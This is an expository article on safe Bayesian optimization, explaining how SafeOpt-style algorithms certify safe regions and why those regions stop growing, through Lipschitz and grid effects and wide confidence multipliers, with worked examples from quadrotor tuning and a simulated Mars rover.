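# Why certified safe sets stop growing during cautious exploration

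## How a certified safe region grows

Safe exploration is the part of machine learning and control theory that studies how agents can learn by trial and error on a real system without breaking anything. In one family of methods, the agent keeps a certified safe set, which contains the settings that the data so far show to be safe with high probability. The agent tries only settings in this set and uses each result to enlarge the set. It starts from a few settings, called the safe seed, that somebody must supply before learning begins.

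Tuning the controller of a quadrotor (a small helicopter with four rotors) is a typical job for such an agent. A simple position controller multiplies the vehicle's distance from its target by one number and its speed by another, then commands a tilt equal to the sum. These two numbers, called gains, determine whether the vehicle settles smoothly, wobbles or crashes. Calculating good gains requires an accurate model of the vehicle, which engineers often lack, so they adjust the gains through test flights. Bayesian optimization automates this process by fitting a statistical model to the flights made so far and choosing the next gains from those that could give excellent results according to the model.

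Unfortunately, the model often has hardly any information about those gains. For example, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) report in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* that ordinary Bayesian optimization would have set both gains to 0.1 for the first flight of their test vehicle, because the model was least certain there. Those gains make the vehicle unstable.

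### A seed and a smoothness assumption

Much of this field builds on the SafeOpt algorithm, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). The paper starts by calling the task hopeless without assumptions about the unknown function. The agent needs a seed, because otherwise its first trial could be unsafe. It also needs the function to have some regularity, because otherwise a safe flight at one pair of gains would carry no information about the next pair, and the certified set could never grow. A seed is usually easy to get, since a simulation or an experienced engineer can often supply a controller that flies badly but does fly. The regularity assumption needs more care, because everything the agent certifies later depends on it.

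The simplest such assumption is a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the safety function can change with distance. If setting x has a safety value f(x) of at least 0.6, the threshold h it must meet is 0, and L is 2, then f cannot drop below the threshold within a distance of 0.3 from x. Every setting in that radius is therefore safe, even if nobody has tried it. In general, a known value f(x) certifies a ball of radius (f(x) − h)/L around x. A measurement near the edge of the ball can certify another ball, so the region spreads.

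Measurements are noisy, though, so the agent never knows f(x) exactly. SafeOpt deals with this through a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. Before any data arrive, the distribution encodes only how large the values of f tend to be and how similar they are at neighbouring settings. The kernel k(x, x′) makes the similarity precise: it gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), and for the kernels in question it falls as the two settings move apart. A parameter called the lengthscale sets how quickly it falls. Given a list y of noisy measurements, the process yields a posterior mean μ(x) and a posterior standard deviation σ(x) for every setting, tried or untried:

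μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) lists the covariances between x and the settings measured so far, K holds the covariances among those settings, I is the identity matrix and s² is the noise variance. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements y. The standard deviation depends on where the agent has measured but not on y, and far from the data it returns to its value before any measurements.

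The quadrotor experiments used a kernel from the Matérn family,

k(x, x′) = κ² (1 + √3 r) exp(−√3 r),

where κ is the standard deviation before any data and r is the distance between the two settings counted in lengthscales. Under this formula the correlation between two settings is about 0.48 at one lengthscale, 0.14 at two and 0.03 at three. A flight is therefore informative about its neighbourhood and about very little else.

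From the mean and the standard deviation come the two bounds that do all the work:

lower bound: l(x) = μ(x) − β σ(x)

upper bound: u(x) = μ(x) + β σ(x)

The quadrotor experiments used a confidence multiplier β of 2. Sui and colleagues write this multiplier as √β. The value needed for a real guarantee depends on the assumed complexity of f and on how much the measurements can reveal about it.

Settings whose lower bound meets the threshold form the certified, or pessimistic, safe set. They are safe even on the worst plausible reading of the data. The optimistic safe set contains every setting whose upper bound meets the threshold, so it includes the certified set along with settings that could still turn out to be safe but that the agent has yet to decide on. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), which covers agents moving through an uncertain environment, computes both sets at every step by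 expanding the current certified set once pessimistically and once optimistically. It then removes states from which the agent could not safely return.

### The SafeOpt loop

SafeOpt repeats a short cycle. In round t it first updates the bounds lₜ and uₜ with the latest measurement. Next it computes the certified safe set by applying the Lipschitz rule to the lower bounds, where d(x, x′) is the distance between two settings:

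Sₜ = { x′ : lₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in Sₜ₋₁ }

Inside this set it looks for settings worth measuring, and there are two reasons why a setting might be. It could be the best one. The potential maximizers are the certified settings whose upper bound reaches at least as high as the best lower bound found anywhere in the set:

Mₜ = { x in Sₜ : uₜ(x) ≥ max lₜ(x′) over all x′ in Sₜ }

Or a measurement there could enlarge the set. The expanders are the certified settings that would certify at least one new setting if their true value turned out to equal their upper bound:

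Gₜ = { x in Sₜ : uₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside Sₜ }

With L = 2 and h = 0 again, a setting with lower bound 0.6 and upper bound 1.0 already certifies every setting within 0.3. If further measurement raised its lower bound to 1.0, it would certify every setting within 0.5. If an uncertified setting lies between 0.3 and 0.5 away, the first setting is an expander, and measuring it more precisely may enlarge the safe region.

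The agent then tries whichever maximizer or expander has the widest interval uₜ(x) − lₜ(x), updates the Gaussian process with the noisy result, and repeats. When all these intervals are narrower than a tolerance ε, it can stop and return the setting with the highest lower bound. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this setting's value is within ε of the best value in the safely reachable set, meaning the settings that one could certify from the seed after learning f to accuracy ε on everything certified along the way.

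Sui and colleagues tested whether keeping a separate list of expanders helps find a good setting. They compared SafeOpt, which keeps one, with Safe-UCB, a simpler rule that always tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound. They drew 100 random functions on a grid of 50 by 50 points, ran both methods from 100 different seeds on each, and allowed 100 measurements per run. SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value on average. In some runs Safe-UCB got stuck at a local optimum because it never measured certain points at the border of its region. Their values were only just above the threshold, too low to make them candidates for the best setting, but better settings lay beyond them. The functions matched the model's assumptions exactly, so the comparison isolates the effect of the selection rule but is weak evidence of how either method performs with a badly chosen kernel.

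Under SafeOpt, the certified set grows in stages. It may not change for several rounds while the intervals inside it narrow and the lists of expanders and maximizers shorten. Then one more measurement raises some lower bound enough to certify new settings, and both lists may lengthen again. The new settings resemble the old ones. In a test on film ratings, with "Return of the Jedi" as the seed for one user, SafeOpt first recommended "The Empire Strikes Back", then "Stargate", "Star Wars" and "Heavy Metal", and all four scored above the threshold.

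In the original algorithm a setting is safe if it performs well enough, so one function serves as both goal and constraint. That is awkward in robotics, where the fastest manoeuvre is often the most dangerous. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, separate the two. Their version, SafeOpt-MC, has a performance function and any number of safety functions gᵢ, each of which must stay at or above zero, and every flight yields a measurement of each. A setting x′ now enters the certified set only if, for every constraint i, some setting x already in the set satisfies

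lᵢ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

Different constraints can be certified from different settings x. One neighbour can be used to certify the quadrotor's tracking error and another its rate of rotation, so the expander test requires only that a setting could help with one constraint. Some settings that pass will expand nothing, because another constraint fails at the same point. The agent again picks the maximizer or expander with the widest interval, now taken over all the functions. If the functions have very different scales, the one with the largest values can dominate that choice, so Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data or the uncertainties.

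### Why the set does not shrink

The bounds of a Gaussian process can rise or fall. A measurement that is low by chance pulls the mean down, and the theory requires a multiplier β that grows with the amount of data. A setting judged by the raw bounds could therefore qualify as safe in one round and fail in the next.

SafeOpt rules this out by intersecting the intervals over time. If Qₜ(x) is the interval that the Gaussian process gives for setting x in the current round, the algorithm works with

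Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ Qₜ(x)

and takes lₜ and uₜ from the ends of Cₜ. Settings in the seed start with the interval from h upwards, all others with the whole number line. Lower bounds can now only rise and upper bounds only fall. The step is legitimate because of what the statistical guarantee covers: with probability at least 1 − δ, for a failure probability δ chosen beforehand, the true value lies in every one of the intervals at once, and in that case it also lies in their intersection.

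A short induction then shows that the certified set never loses a member. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), an earlier version of the SafeOpt-MC paper, gives the argument in full. Whatever certified a setting in the last round is still in the set, and its lower bound is at least as high as before, so the certificate still holds. The convergence proof also relies on this nesting. While the certified set stays the same, the pool of expanders and maximizers can only shrink, so the agent keeps measuring within the same pool and the uncertainty there has to fall. After a bounded number of rounds, either the set grows or the widest interval has dropped to ε.

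In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) get the same monotone growth more directly by defining each new safe set as every setting that passes the test now or has passed it before. The drawback of both methods is that an unsafe setting stays in the set once it has entered, which can happen if the intervals miss the true value, either with probability δ or because the kernel is wrong.

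### Certifying without a Lipschitz constant

Few engineers know the Lipschitz constant of a function they have never seen. The agent may try unsafe settings if their guess is too low, and it explores slowly if the guess is too high. The kernel already contains a smoothness assumption. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the Matérn kernel implies, with high probability, a Lipschitz constant that depends on the ratio of κ to the lengthscale. They consider the kernel easier to specify than the constant.

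Many implementations therefore drop L and certify a setting whenever its own lower bound clears the threshold:

S = S₀ ∪ { x : lᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every constraint i }

where S₀ is the seed. Sui and colleagues had already mentioned this option in 2015. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes the parameters of a radio network, certifies points in this way.

Finding expanders takes more computation without L. In the 2015 quadrotor paper, the program tests a candidate setting x by adding a made-up, noise-free measurement equal to the upper bound u(x), recomputing the Gaussian process, and checking whether any new settings would then qualify. If so, x is an expander. Testing every certified setting this way would be slow, but the agent needs only the most uncertain candidate. The program can therefore check settings in order of decreasing interval width, skip those with narrower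 intervals than the most uncertain maximizer, and stop at the first expander it finds.

Under this rule, the higher a measurement is above the threshold, the farther away it can certify other settings. For example, suppose that we use the Matérn kernel above with β = 2, and that the threshold equals the mean assumed before any data. After a single noise-free measurement one κ above the threshold, the lower bound stays above the threshold out to about 0.32 lengthscales. A result two κ above the threshold certifies settings out to about 0.62 lengthscales. A result exactly at the threshold certifies only the measured setting.

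The safety guarantee still holds after this change if the confidence intervals are valid, but the growth guarantee is weaker. Berkenkamp and colleagues concede that full exploration of the safely reachable set is difficult to prove for this version. They also take the bounds from the current Gaussian process without intersecting them with earlier bounds, so any setting outside the seed can later lose its certificate. Sui and colleagues prove a convergence result for a hybrid that accepts either kind of certificate, but its bound on the number of measurements is worse because it depends on the size of the whole domain instead of the size of the reachable set.

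*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) keeps the form of the Lipschitz test for expanders but replaces L times distance with the function's RKHS norm (a measure of its complexity in terms of the kernel) times a distance defined by the kernel. The test no longer uses L, but someone still has to supply a value for the norm.

### The quadrotor flights

Berkenkamp and colleagues ran the first real-robot test of the method in 2015, on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 that had to move one metre sideways within a five-second trial. They considered 10,000 combinations of two controller gains, each between −0.6 and 0.1, and deliberately included positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. The seed was a single pair, −0.4 and −0.4, which gave a stable but poor controller. They set both lengthscales to 0.05, a fourteenth of each gain's range, and counted a controller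 as safe if it did not perform significantly worse than the seed.

After 30 flights the agent had found gains that gave a quick and smooth response, and no flight had fallen below the threshold. Its first three trials were close to the seed and gave it enough data to establish a safe neighbourhood. It then sampled more coarsely to expand that neighbourhood, and finally more densely again around the best gains.

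The threshold had to be lower than the seed's own performance. If the two had been equal, as in the calculation above for a measurement exactly at the threshold, the agent could not have certified any neighbouring gains and would have stayed where it was. The agent relies on the margin between the seed's performance and the threshold to take its first step.

Berkenkamp and colleagues later moved to a more elaborate nonlinear controller, and their first attempt ended in a serious crash. They had again defined safety through performance alone, this time measured by the average tracking error. Performance on that measure improves as the settings become more aggressive, then drops abruptly when the vehicle crashes. A Gaussian process with this kernel assumes there is no such abrupt drop, so the certificates near the edge were worthless. They then added a second constraint that limited the vehicle's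 angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second, a limit the vehicle would exceed before it crashed. With this constraint, the agent explored up to the border of the safe region and stopped there without a violation. It found settings somewhat faster than a cautious engineer's first guess.

In a further test, the vehicle flew circles of one metre radius, starting at one metre per second. The agent treated speed as an extra input to the kernel, which let it apply what it had learned at lower speeds to higher ones. Berkenkamp and colleagues report that it safely raised the speed to 1.8 metres per second, where the limit on tracking error prevented further increases.

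These results are encouraging, but they come from one vehicle with two parameters at a time, and the method is mostly applicable to low-dimensional problems, according to the paper. They are better evidence of safety than of coverage. Nobody flew the uncertified gains in the first experiment because they might have been unsafe, so we don't know how many of them would have been safe.

### What a stall is

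A stall is a stop or near-stop in the growth of the certified safe set while truly safe points remain uncertified. The normal pauses between SafeOpt's stages are not stalls, and neither is a stop that occurs because the set already covers everything safe. These cases can be hard to tell apart while the algorithm is running. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) ends its search when no maximizers or expanders are left, but an agent can run out of expanders while much of the safe region is still uncertified. The loss may be large, since the best solution can lie in the uncertified part. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) notes that for agents that learn whole policies (rules for choosing actions), the optimal policy may lie outside the initial safe set because certification is pessimistic, so the agent has to expand the set to reach it.

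A certified safe region can stop growing for several reasons. Near the threshold, the margin left after subtracting the tolerance ε may be too small to cover the distance to the next setting. Wide confidence intervals can keep the lower bound below the threshold at points whose true value is well above it. An agent that moves through a space of states must also be able to return, which excludes safe states with no certified path back. Methods that certify stability with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must keep falling as the system settles, can only certify regions whose shape fits that function. Two safe regions may be separated by unsafe ground that is too wide for any certified step to cross. An agent may also take measurements where they certify little or nothing useful, so the region grows very slowly even though nothing blocks it.

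## Where growth stops even when the bounds are correct

The certified safe set can stop growing well short of the real boundary even if the seed is safe, the Lipschitz constant is valid and every confidence interval contains the true value. We can see why by asking how far an agent could expand the set if it knew the constraint almost exactly at every setting it had already certified.

Berkenkamp and colleagues answer this with a one-step expansion operator. For a certified set S, a constraint g that must stay at or above zero, and a tolerance ε, the operator is

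R_ε(S) = S ∪ { x : g(x′) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0 for some x′ in S }

This operator is SafeOpt's certification rule with the lower bound l(x′) replaced by g(x′) − ε, the true value minus the error the agent tolerates. The safely reachable set R̄_ε(S₀) is the result of applying the operator repeatedly, starting from the seed S₀, until the set stops changing.

### What the completeness theorems guarantee

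Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, carry this construction over to agents that move from state to state, such as a rover. They call exploration complete and safe if the final certified set S satisfies

R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ S ⊆ R̄₀(S₀)

The agent certifies at least everything reachable at tolerance ε and at most everything reachable at tolerance zero. The SafeMDP algorithm provably reaches such a certified set after finitely many measurements, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a moving agent, the operator also has conditions on reaching a state and returning from it, which a later section covers. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove the same two inclusions for SafeOpt-MC.

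When the intervals are correct, a lower bound never exceeds the true value, so the agent can certify at most what it could certify if it knew g exactly.

The lower limit follows by contradiction. Suppose that growth has ended but some uncertified setting x still belongs to R_ε(S). Then S contains a setting x′ with g(x′) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0. The upper bound at x′ is at least g(x′), so x′ counts as an expander, and the agent keeps measuring expanders until their intervals are no wider than ε. At that point the lower bound at x′ is at least g(x′) − ε, which is enough to certify x. So growth had not ended after all. Since the domain is finite, the set can grow only a finite number of times, and the process comes to a halt. (How many measurements this takes is a matter for a later section.)

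The performance guarantee is only that the agent ends within ε of the best value in R̄_ε(S₀). The best setting in that set may be much worse than the best safe setting overall, and the theorem puts no limit on the difference.

### Steps shorten towards the boundary

Let m be the safety margin at a certified setting, the amount by which the constraint exceeds its threshold. Knowing the constraint there to accuracy ε certifies neighbours within a distance of

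(m − ε)/L

and no farther. Far inside the safe region the margin is large and the agent takes long steps. Near the boundary the margin approaches ε and the steps approach zero.

Some constraints leave only a small margin at every setting. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the quadrotor could hardly do its manoeuvre with an angular velocity below 0.4 radians per second, and the limit was 0.5, so the typical margin was less than 0.1. They modelled this constraint with a Matérn kernel that had κ = 0.25 and a lengthscale of 0.2. One standard deviation of the slope is then √3·κ divided by the lengthscale, or about 2.2 per unit of the parameter. Even if L were only 2.2, a margin of 0.1 would certify only settings less than 0.05 units away.

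A small example shows how this limits the final set. The constraint is g(x) = 1 − |x| with threshold 0, so every x from −1 to 1 is safe. The seed is x = 0, the tolerance is 0.1, and the agent considers only points on a grid with spacing 0.1. The true slope has magnitude 1, so any L of 1 or more is valid.

With L = 2, the seed has a margin of 1 and certifies everything within 0.45, so the safe set reaches the grid point 0.4. That point has a margin of 0.6 and certifies another 0.25, which extends the set to 0.6. Two more expansions reach 0.7 and then 0.8. At 0.8 the margin is 0.2 and the permitted step is 0.05, too short to reach the next grid point. Growth stops there, although 0.9 and 1.0 are both safe.

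| L | Reach of the first step | Final extent, ε = 0.1 | Final extent, ε = 0 | Safe grid points certified at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 19 of 21 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 17 of 21 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 11 of 21 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 of 21 |

The two columns for the final extent are the limits in the completeness theorem. With L = 10, the reachable set at ε = 0.1 is the seed alone, so an agent that never leaves its seed has explored completely by the theorem's definition. The guarantee about the optimum becomes just as weak. If performance were f(x) = x, the best safe value would be 1.0, but with L = 5 the best value in the reachable set is 0.5, and the theorem guarantees only a result within 0.1 of that.

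Berkenkamp and colleagues describe the reachable set as the best one can do without violating the constraints, but this is true only of an agent that has to rely on the given L. In the example, an agent with L = 1 is just as safe as one with L = 5 and gets almost twice as far.

### What the grid adds

Without a grid, the same agent with L = 2 certifies points out to 0.45, then 0.675, then 0.7875. The remaining distance to the limit of 0.9 halves each time, so the region keeps growing but never reaches it. For a general L, each expansion multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 1/L. Coming within 0.01 of the limit takes one expansion with L = 1, seven with L = 2, 21 with L = 5 and 43 with L = 10.

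So in the continuous case every valid L leads to the same limit, and a value that is too high costs time. Each expansion needs new measurements near the edge, however, so an agent with a fixed budget of trials still ends up with less territory. The grid makes this loss permanent, because it cuts off every step shorter than its spacing. With spacing s, a point can certify its neighbour only if

m ≥ ε + L·s

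The agent cannot reach the last strip, between 0.9 and 1.0, because margins there are smaller than ε. A finer grid or a better L would not help, so the agent would have to measure more precisely.

In the example the final extent is 0.9 − (L − 1)·s. With L = 10, the agent could not leave its seed at a spacing of 0.1, but it reaches 0.81 at a spacing of 0.01. A finer grid does not weaken the safety guarantee, because the Lipschitz rule certifies every point in a ball, whether or not it is on the grid. It does require more computation. A spacing of 0.01 on the interval from −1 to 1 gives 201 points for one parameter, about 40,000 for two and more than 300 billion for five. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) lists this reliance on a discrete search space among the main obstacles to using SafeOpt in higher dimensions.

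Turchetta and colleagues ran into the grid problem when they tested SafeMDP on a map of Mars. A simulated rover explored an area of 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares to match the map's resolution. With squares of this size, they had to tune the kernel's parameters to get both safety and satisfactory exploration. They add that on a finer grid, more cautious parameters would also have generalized to neighbouring squares. After tuning, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. Some moves closer to a crater were also safe, but certifying them would have required more data. The experiment used a constant confidence multiplier instead of the one in the theorem, so it shows what the method can do in practice but does not test the formal guarantee.

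### Telling a permanent stop from slow growth

SafeMDP's termination rule stops exploration when no expanders are left or when the widest confidence interval among the expanders is at most ε.

When there are no expanders, no uncertified point would pass the test even if every certified point were as safe as its upper bound allows. Upper bounds can only fall in the original algorithms, so further measurements can't enlarge the safe set unless someone changes L, the grid or the model. If there are expanders but all their intervals are no wider than ε, more precise measurements might still certify something, and lowering the tolerance would make the agent resume exploring.

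A practitioner can tell whether growth has stopped or only paused by recording three numbers in each round: the size of the certified set, the number of expanders, and the width of the widest interval among the expanders. If the size is constant but that width is still above ε and falling, growth has paused while the agent makes its estimates precise enough for its next step.

After the rule has ended the search, recomputing the certified set from the existing data can show what blocked its growth. If the set grows on a finer grid, the grid was the obstacle, and the agent can safely continue with the new points. If it grows much larger with a smaller L, the result depends heavily on L. That is no evidence that the smaller value is correct, so the agent should not act on the enlarged set.

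None of this shows how much safe territory is missing. The optimistic safe set gives an upper limit, but usually a loose one, because the intervals are wide far from the data and almost any point there could turn out to be safe.

The rule is also less reliable in the many implementations that certify points directly from the Gaussian process. Their bounds can move in both directions, so a point that isn't an expander now may become one later. Some of these implementations still use L to choose expanders, as Turchetta and colleagues did on the Mars map. If L is too high in these cases, the list of expanders can be empty even though the Gaussian process could still certify new points.

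Bottero and colleagues tested SafeOpt on a one-dimensional function where the agent has to pass through a long stretch that barely satisfies the constraint before it finds the best reachable setting. Over 50 runs, SafeOpt took longer to get through when L was either too high or too low. When L is too high, points in that stretch fail the expander test because their margins are too small to cover the next step. If L is too low, the agent wastes measurements on points that pass the test but have no realistic chance of enlarging the safe set.

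### The two ways of getting L wrong

In the original algorithm, where L also decides what is safe, overestimating L has very different consequences from underestimating it. The table shows the effect of an overestimate. For an underestimate, take the same constraint and set L to 0.5, half the true slope. The seed still has a margin of 1, and (1 − 0.1)/0.5 = 1.8, so the agent certifies everything out to 1.8 in a single expansion. The constraint at that point is −0.8, a violation, even though every confidence interval the agent used was correct. The agent may well try that point next, because points far from the data have the widest intervals.

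An engineer is also more likely to notice an overestimate of L in time, because it makes growth slow from the start. An underestimate makes growth fast, which looks like success until the first violation.

Choosing the constant indirectly through a kernel leads to the same dilemma, since a shorter lengthscale implies a steeper function. Berkenkamp and colleagues set the lengthscales for their nonlinear quadrotor controller to 0.05 to encourage caution. These settings turned out to be conservative for the real vehicle, so more flights were needed.

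### Estimating L from data

The obvious remedy is to learn L during exploration, but the estimate errs on the unsafe side until it converges. Two exact measurements give a slope, the difference in value divided by the distance, and L must be at least as large as the steepest slope in the data. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) analyses an estimator of this kind, which picks the smallest constant consistent with the data, and proves that it converges to the true constant as the data accumulate. If the assumed noise limit is right, the true constant is also consistent with the data, so the estimate can never be larger than the true constant.

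*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that nobody can estimate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant without sampling every input, because the constant is a supremum over the whole domain. The data do allow a lower confidence bound, which the paper proves to be consistent. Lowering the confidence level makes this bound exceed the true constant more often, which gives an upper bound "in some sense", but the user cannot tell whether it does so in a particular case.

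Other results are more encouraging but need data that a cautious agent cannot collect. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) shows that with enough samples the estimate is close to the true value with high probability. Its formula requires 461 samples for an error rate of 1% and a confidence of 99%. However, the samples must come from a fixed distribution. The error rate is the share of that distribution on which the estimate fails, so a steep drop in a rarely sampled region hardly affects it.

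*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) considers this worst case, in which the function is steepest at a single point. With n uniform random samples in q dimensions, the paper bounds the probability of missing the true constant by more than η by

3·exp(−n·c·η^(2q−1))

where c is a constant that depends on q. The number of samples needed therefore grows in proportion to 1/η^(2q−1). For η = 0.1 that factor is 10 in one dimension, 1,000 in two and 100,000 in three.

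A safe agent is also limited because it can sample only inside its certified set. If the safety function is steepest outside that set, no number of safe measurements will reveal its maximum slope.

The remaining source for L is knowledge from outside the experiment. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulations, and notes that control engineers commonly assume a known Lipschitz bound. Fiedler and colleagues go further with Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), which bases safety only on L and a known limit on the noise. Subtracting this limit from a measurement gives a guaranteed lower bound at that point, and the Lipschitz rule extends the bound to neighbouring points. The Gaussian process only chooses where to measure. An error in L is therefore at least as dangerous under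 this scheme. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends the method to several constraints and applies it to a safety-critical control problem in a car.

Bottero and colleagues instead remove L from the definition of the reachable set. Their operator adds a point only if every Gaussian process that is consistent with the true constraint, and accurate to ε on the current set, would certify it. They prove that their algorithm eventually certifies everything reachable in this sense, which fills part of the gap in the theory of methods without a Lipschitz constant. The proof covers only finite domains and requires a correct kernel and a bound B on the function's RKHS norm. For the Matérn kernel above, such a bound implies a valid Lipschitz constant, √3·B·κ divided by the lengthscale. But B is no easier to find than L, and Bottero and colleagues call it difficult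 to estimate in practice.

A correct L from physics or simulation can still slow or stop growth, because it has to cover the steepest place in the domain. If the constraint falls ten times as fast at one distant edge as it does around the seed, the agent must use the steeper slope everywhere. Its steps around the seed are then a tenth of the length that would be safe there, and on a coarse grid that can be too short to leave the seed.

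## How wide confidence bounds keep the agent near its start

An agent can stop early even if it knows the constraint to accuracy ε everywhere it has measured, and at the start of a run its knowledge is far less accurate. The posterior standard deviation σ is large at untried settings, so the multiplier β in the lower bound μ(x) − βσ(x) largely determines how far from its first measurements the agent can certify settings as safe. With β = 2 the agent can usually start expanding its safe set, but with the value from the original safety proofs it may never leave its seed, however safe the nearby settings are.

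### What the multiplier has to cover

A modest multiplier is enough for one setting in one round. If the model is right, the true value lies more than 1.64 standard deviations below the posterior mean only 5% of the time. But the agent relies on many lower bounds, and a single one that is too high can cause an accident. The quadrotor agent chose among 10,000 pairs of gains over 30 flights, which makes 300,000 lower bounds. To keep the chance of any error below 5%, we can allow each bound an error probability of 5%/300,000, which requires a multiplier of about 5.1. Neighbouring bounds tend to fail together, so a somewhat smaller multiplier would probably be enough.

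This calculation treats the constraint as a random draw from the Gaussian process. But a real vehicle has one fixed constraint, and its owner wants a guarantee for that constraint, not an average over possible constraints. The proofs for SafeOpt and related algorithms therefore assume that the constraint function is fixed and that its RKHS norm is at most B.

The norm bound covers what the agent has not measured. Many functions pass through the same data, and those with norm at most B can differ from the posterior mean by up to B standard deviations, even without noise. In the newer formulas below, β is therefore never smaller than B. Noise requires an extra allowance, because errors in the measurements shift the mean. How large this allowance must be depends on the information capacity γ, which for n measurements is the largest value of

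½ ln det(I + K/s²)

over all choices of n settings. With a noise level s of 0.1 and a prior standard deviation of 1, a measurement at a setting unrelated to all the others adds ½ ln 101, or about 2.3. A repeated measurement adds less each time. A shorter lengthscale makes more settings unrelated to each other and so raises γ.

Niranjan Srinivas and colleagues proved the older formula for β in 2010, and the analyses of SafeOpt and SafeMDP rely on it. Turchetta and colleagues write the multiplier as √β, so in the notation used here the formula is

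β = √(2B² + 300 γ ln³(t/δ))

where t is the round and δ the permitted probability of failure. Sayak Ray Chowdhury and Aditya Gopalan later proved a much smaller bound, which Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, state as

β = B + 4s √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

For the same function and data, with B = 1, s = 0.1, γ = 10, δ = 0.05 and t = 100, the older formula gives about 1,148 standard deviations and the newer one about 2.5. Most of the difference comes from the factor of 300 and the cubed logarithm in the older formula, so an agent that stalls with that formula does so because the proof behind it is loose.

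Fiedler and colleagues quote the newer theorem with √2 in place of the 4, which lowers the multiplier to about 1.5. They also state that these small multipliers require the Gaussian process to assume a noise variance of at least 1, whereas the true variance in the example is 0.01. An agent that assumes so much noise learns slowly. If every measurement at a new setting comes out at 1, which is one prior standard deviation above the threshold, the agent with β = 2.5 needs eight of them before it can certify that setting from those measurements alone.

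They prefer a bound that follows from work by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and that the agent can compute from its own measurements. If the model assumes the true noise variance, and this is below 1, the bound is

β = B + √(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Here K covers only the settings the agent has measured. This helps an agent that is still close to its seed, because its measurements overlap and the determinant stays small. In the example, β is about 4.3 after one measurement and reaches 6.1 once the data contain as much information as γ = 10 allows. So a provable multiplier for this easy case is roughly two to three times the usual choice of 2.

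### How far one measurement reaches

We can calculate what these multipliers mean for the first step. Suppose that the agent certifies settings directly from the Gaussian process, and that it has made one noise-free measurement y. The threshold and the prior mean are both 0, and the kernel is the squared exponential with variance 1,

k(r) = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²))

where r is the distance from the measurement and ℓ the lengthscale. At distance r the posterior mean is k·y and the posterior variance is 1 − k². The agent can certify that point if

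k·y ≥ β √(1 − k²)

Squaring both sides and solving for k² gives k² ≥ β²/(β² + y²). Since k² = exp(−r²/ℓ²), the certified radius is

r = ℓ √(ln(1 + y²/β²))

If β is much larger than y, the radius is close to ℓ·y/β, so doubling the multiplier halves the step.

| Multiplier β | Radius for y = 1, in lengthscales | Radius for y = 0.5, in lengthscales |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
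| 4 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 6.1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 1,148 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |

With β = 1,148, even a grid with 1,000 points per lengthscale is too coarse for the agent to take its first step. Noise adds to the problem by leaving some uncertainty at the measured point itself. At a noise level of 0.1, the agent would have to repeat the measurement about 13,000 times before the lower bound there reached zero, and the multiplier would keep growing in the meantime.

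The norm bound B also limits the first step. Under a kernel with variance 1, a function with norm B never exceeds B, so y is at most B. Since β is at least B, y/β is at most 1 and the radius is at most 0.83 lengthscales, even with noise-free measurements and B equal to the true norm. If the engineer sets B at twice the true norm, the limit falls to 0.47 lengthscales, and at ten times it falls to 0.10.

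An engineer can lengthen the step by raising the prior mean above the threshold, but that means assuming untested settings are safe until the data show otherwise. If the prior mean exceeds the threshold by more than β prior standard deviations, the agent certifies the whole domain before measuring anything.

### Fixing the multiplier by hand

Practitioners have mostly dealt with the problem by picking a small constant. The quadrotor and Mars experiments both used 2, the robot-learning method GoSafe used 3, and its successor GoSafeOpt used 4. Even the 2017 paper that states the newer formula sets β to 2 in its experiment, because the theoretical intervals are conservative. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate then holds with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states together.

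Fiedler and colleagues object that a constant chosen this way voids the guarantee. They know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a theoretically valid multiplier. A user also cannot find a good constant by trial and error, because each failed try would be the kind of accident the method is meant to prevent.

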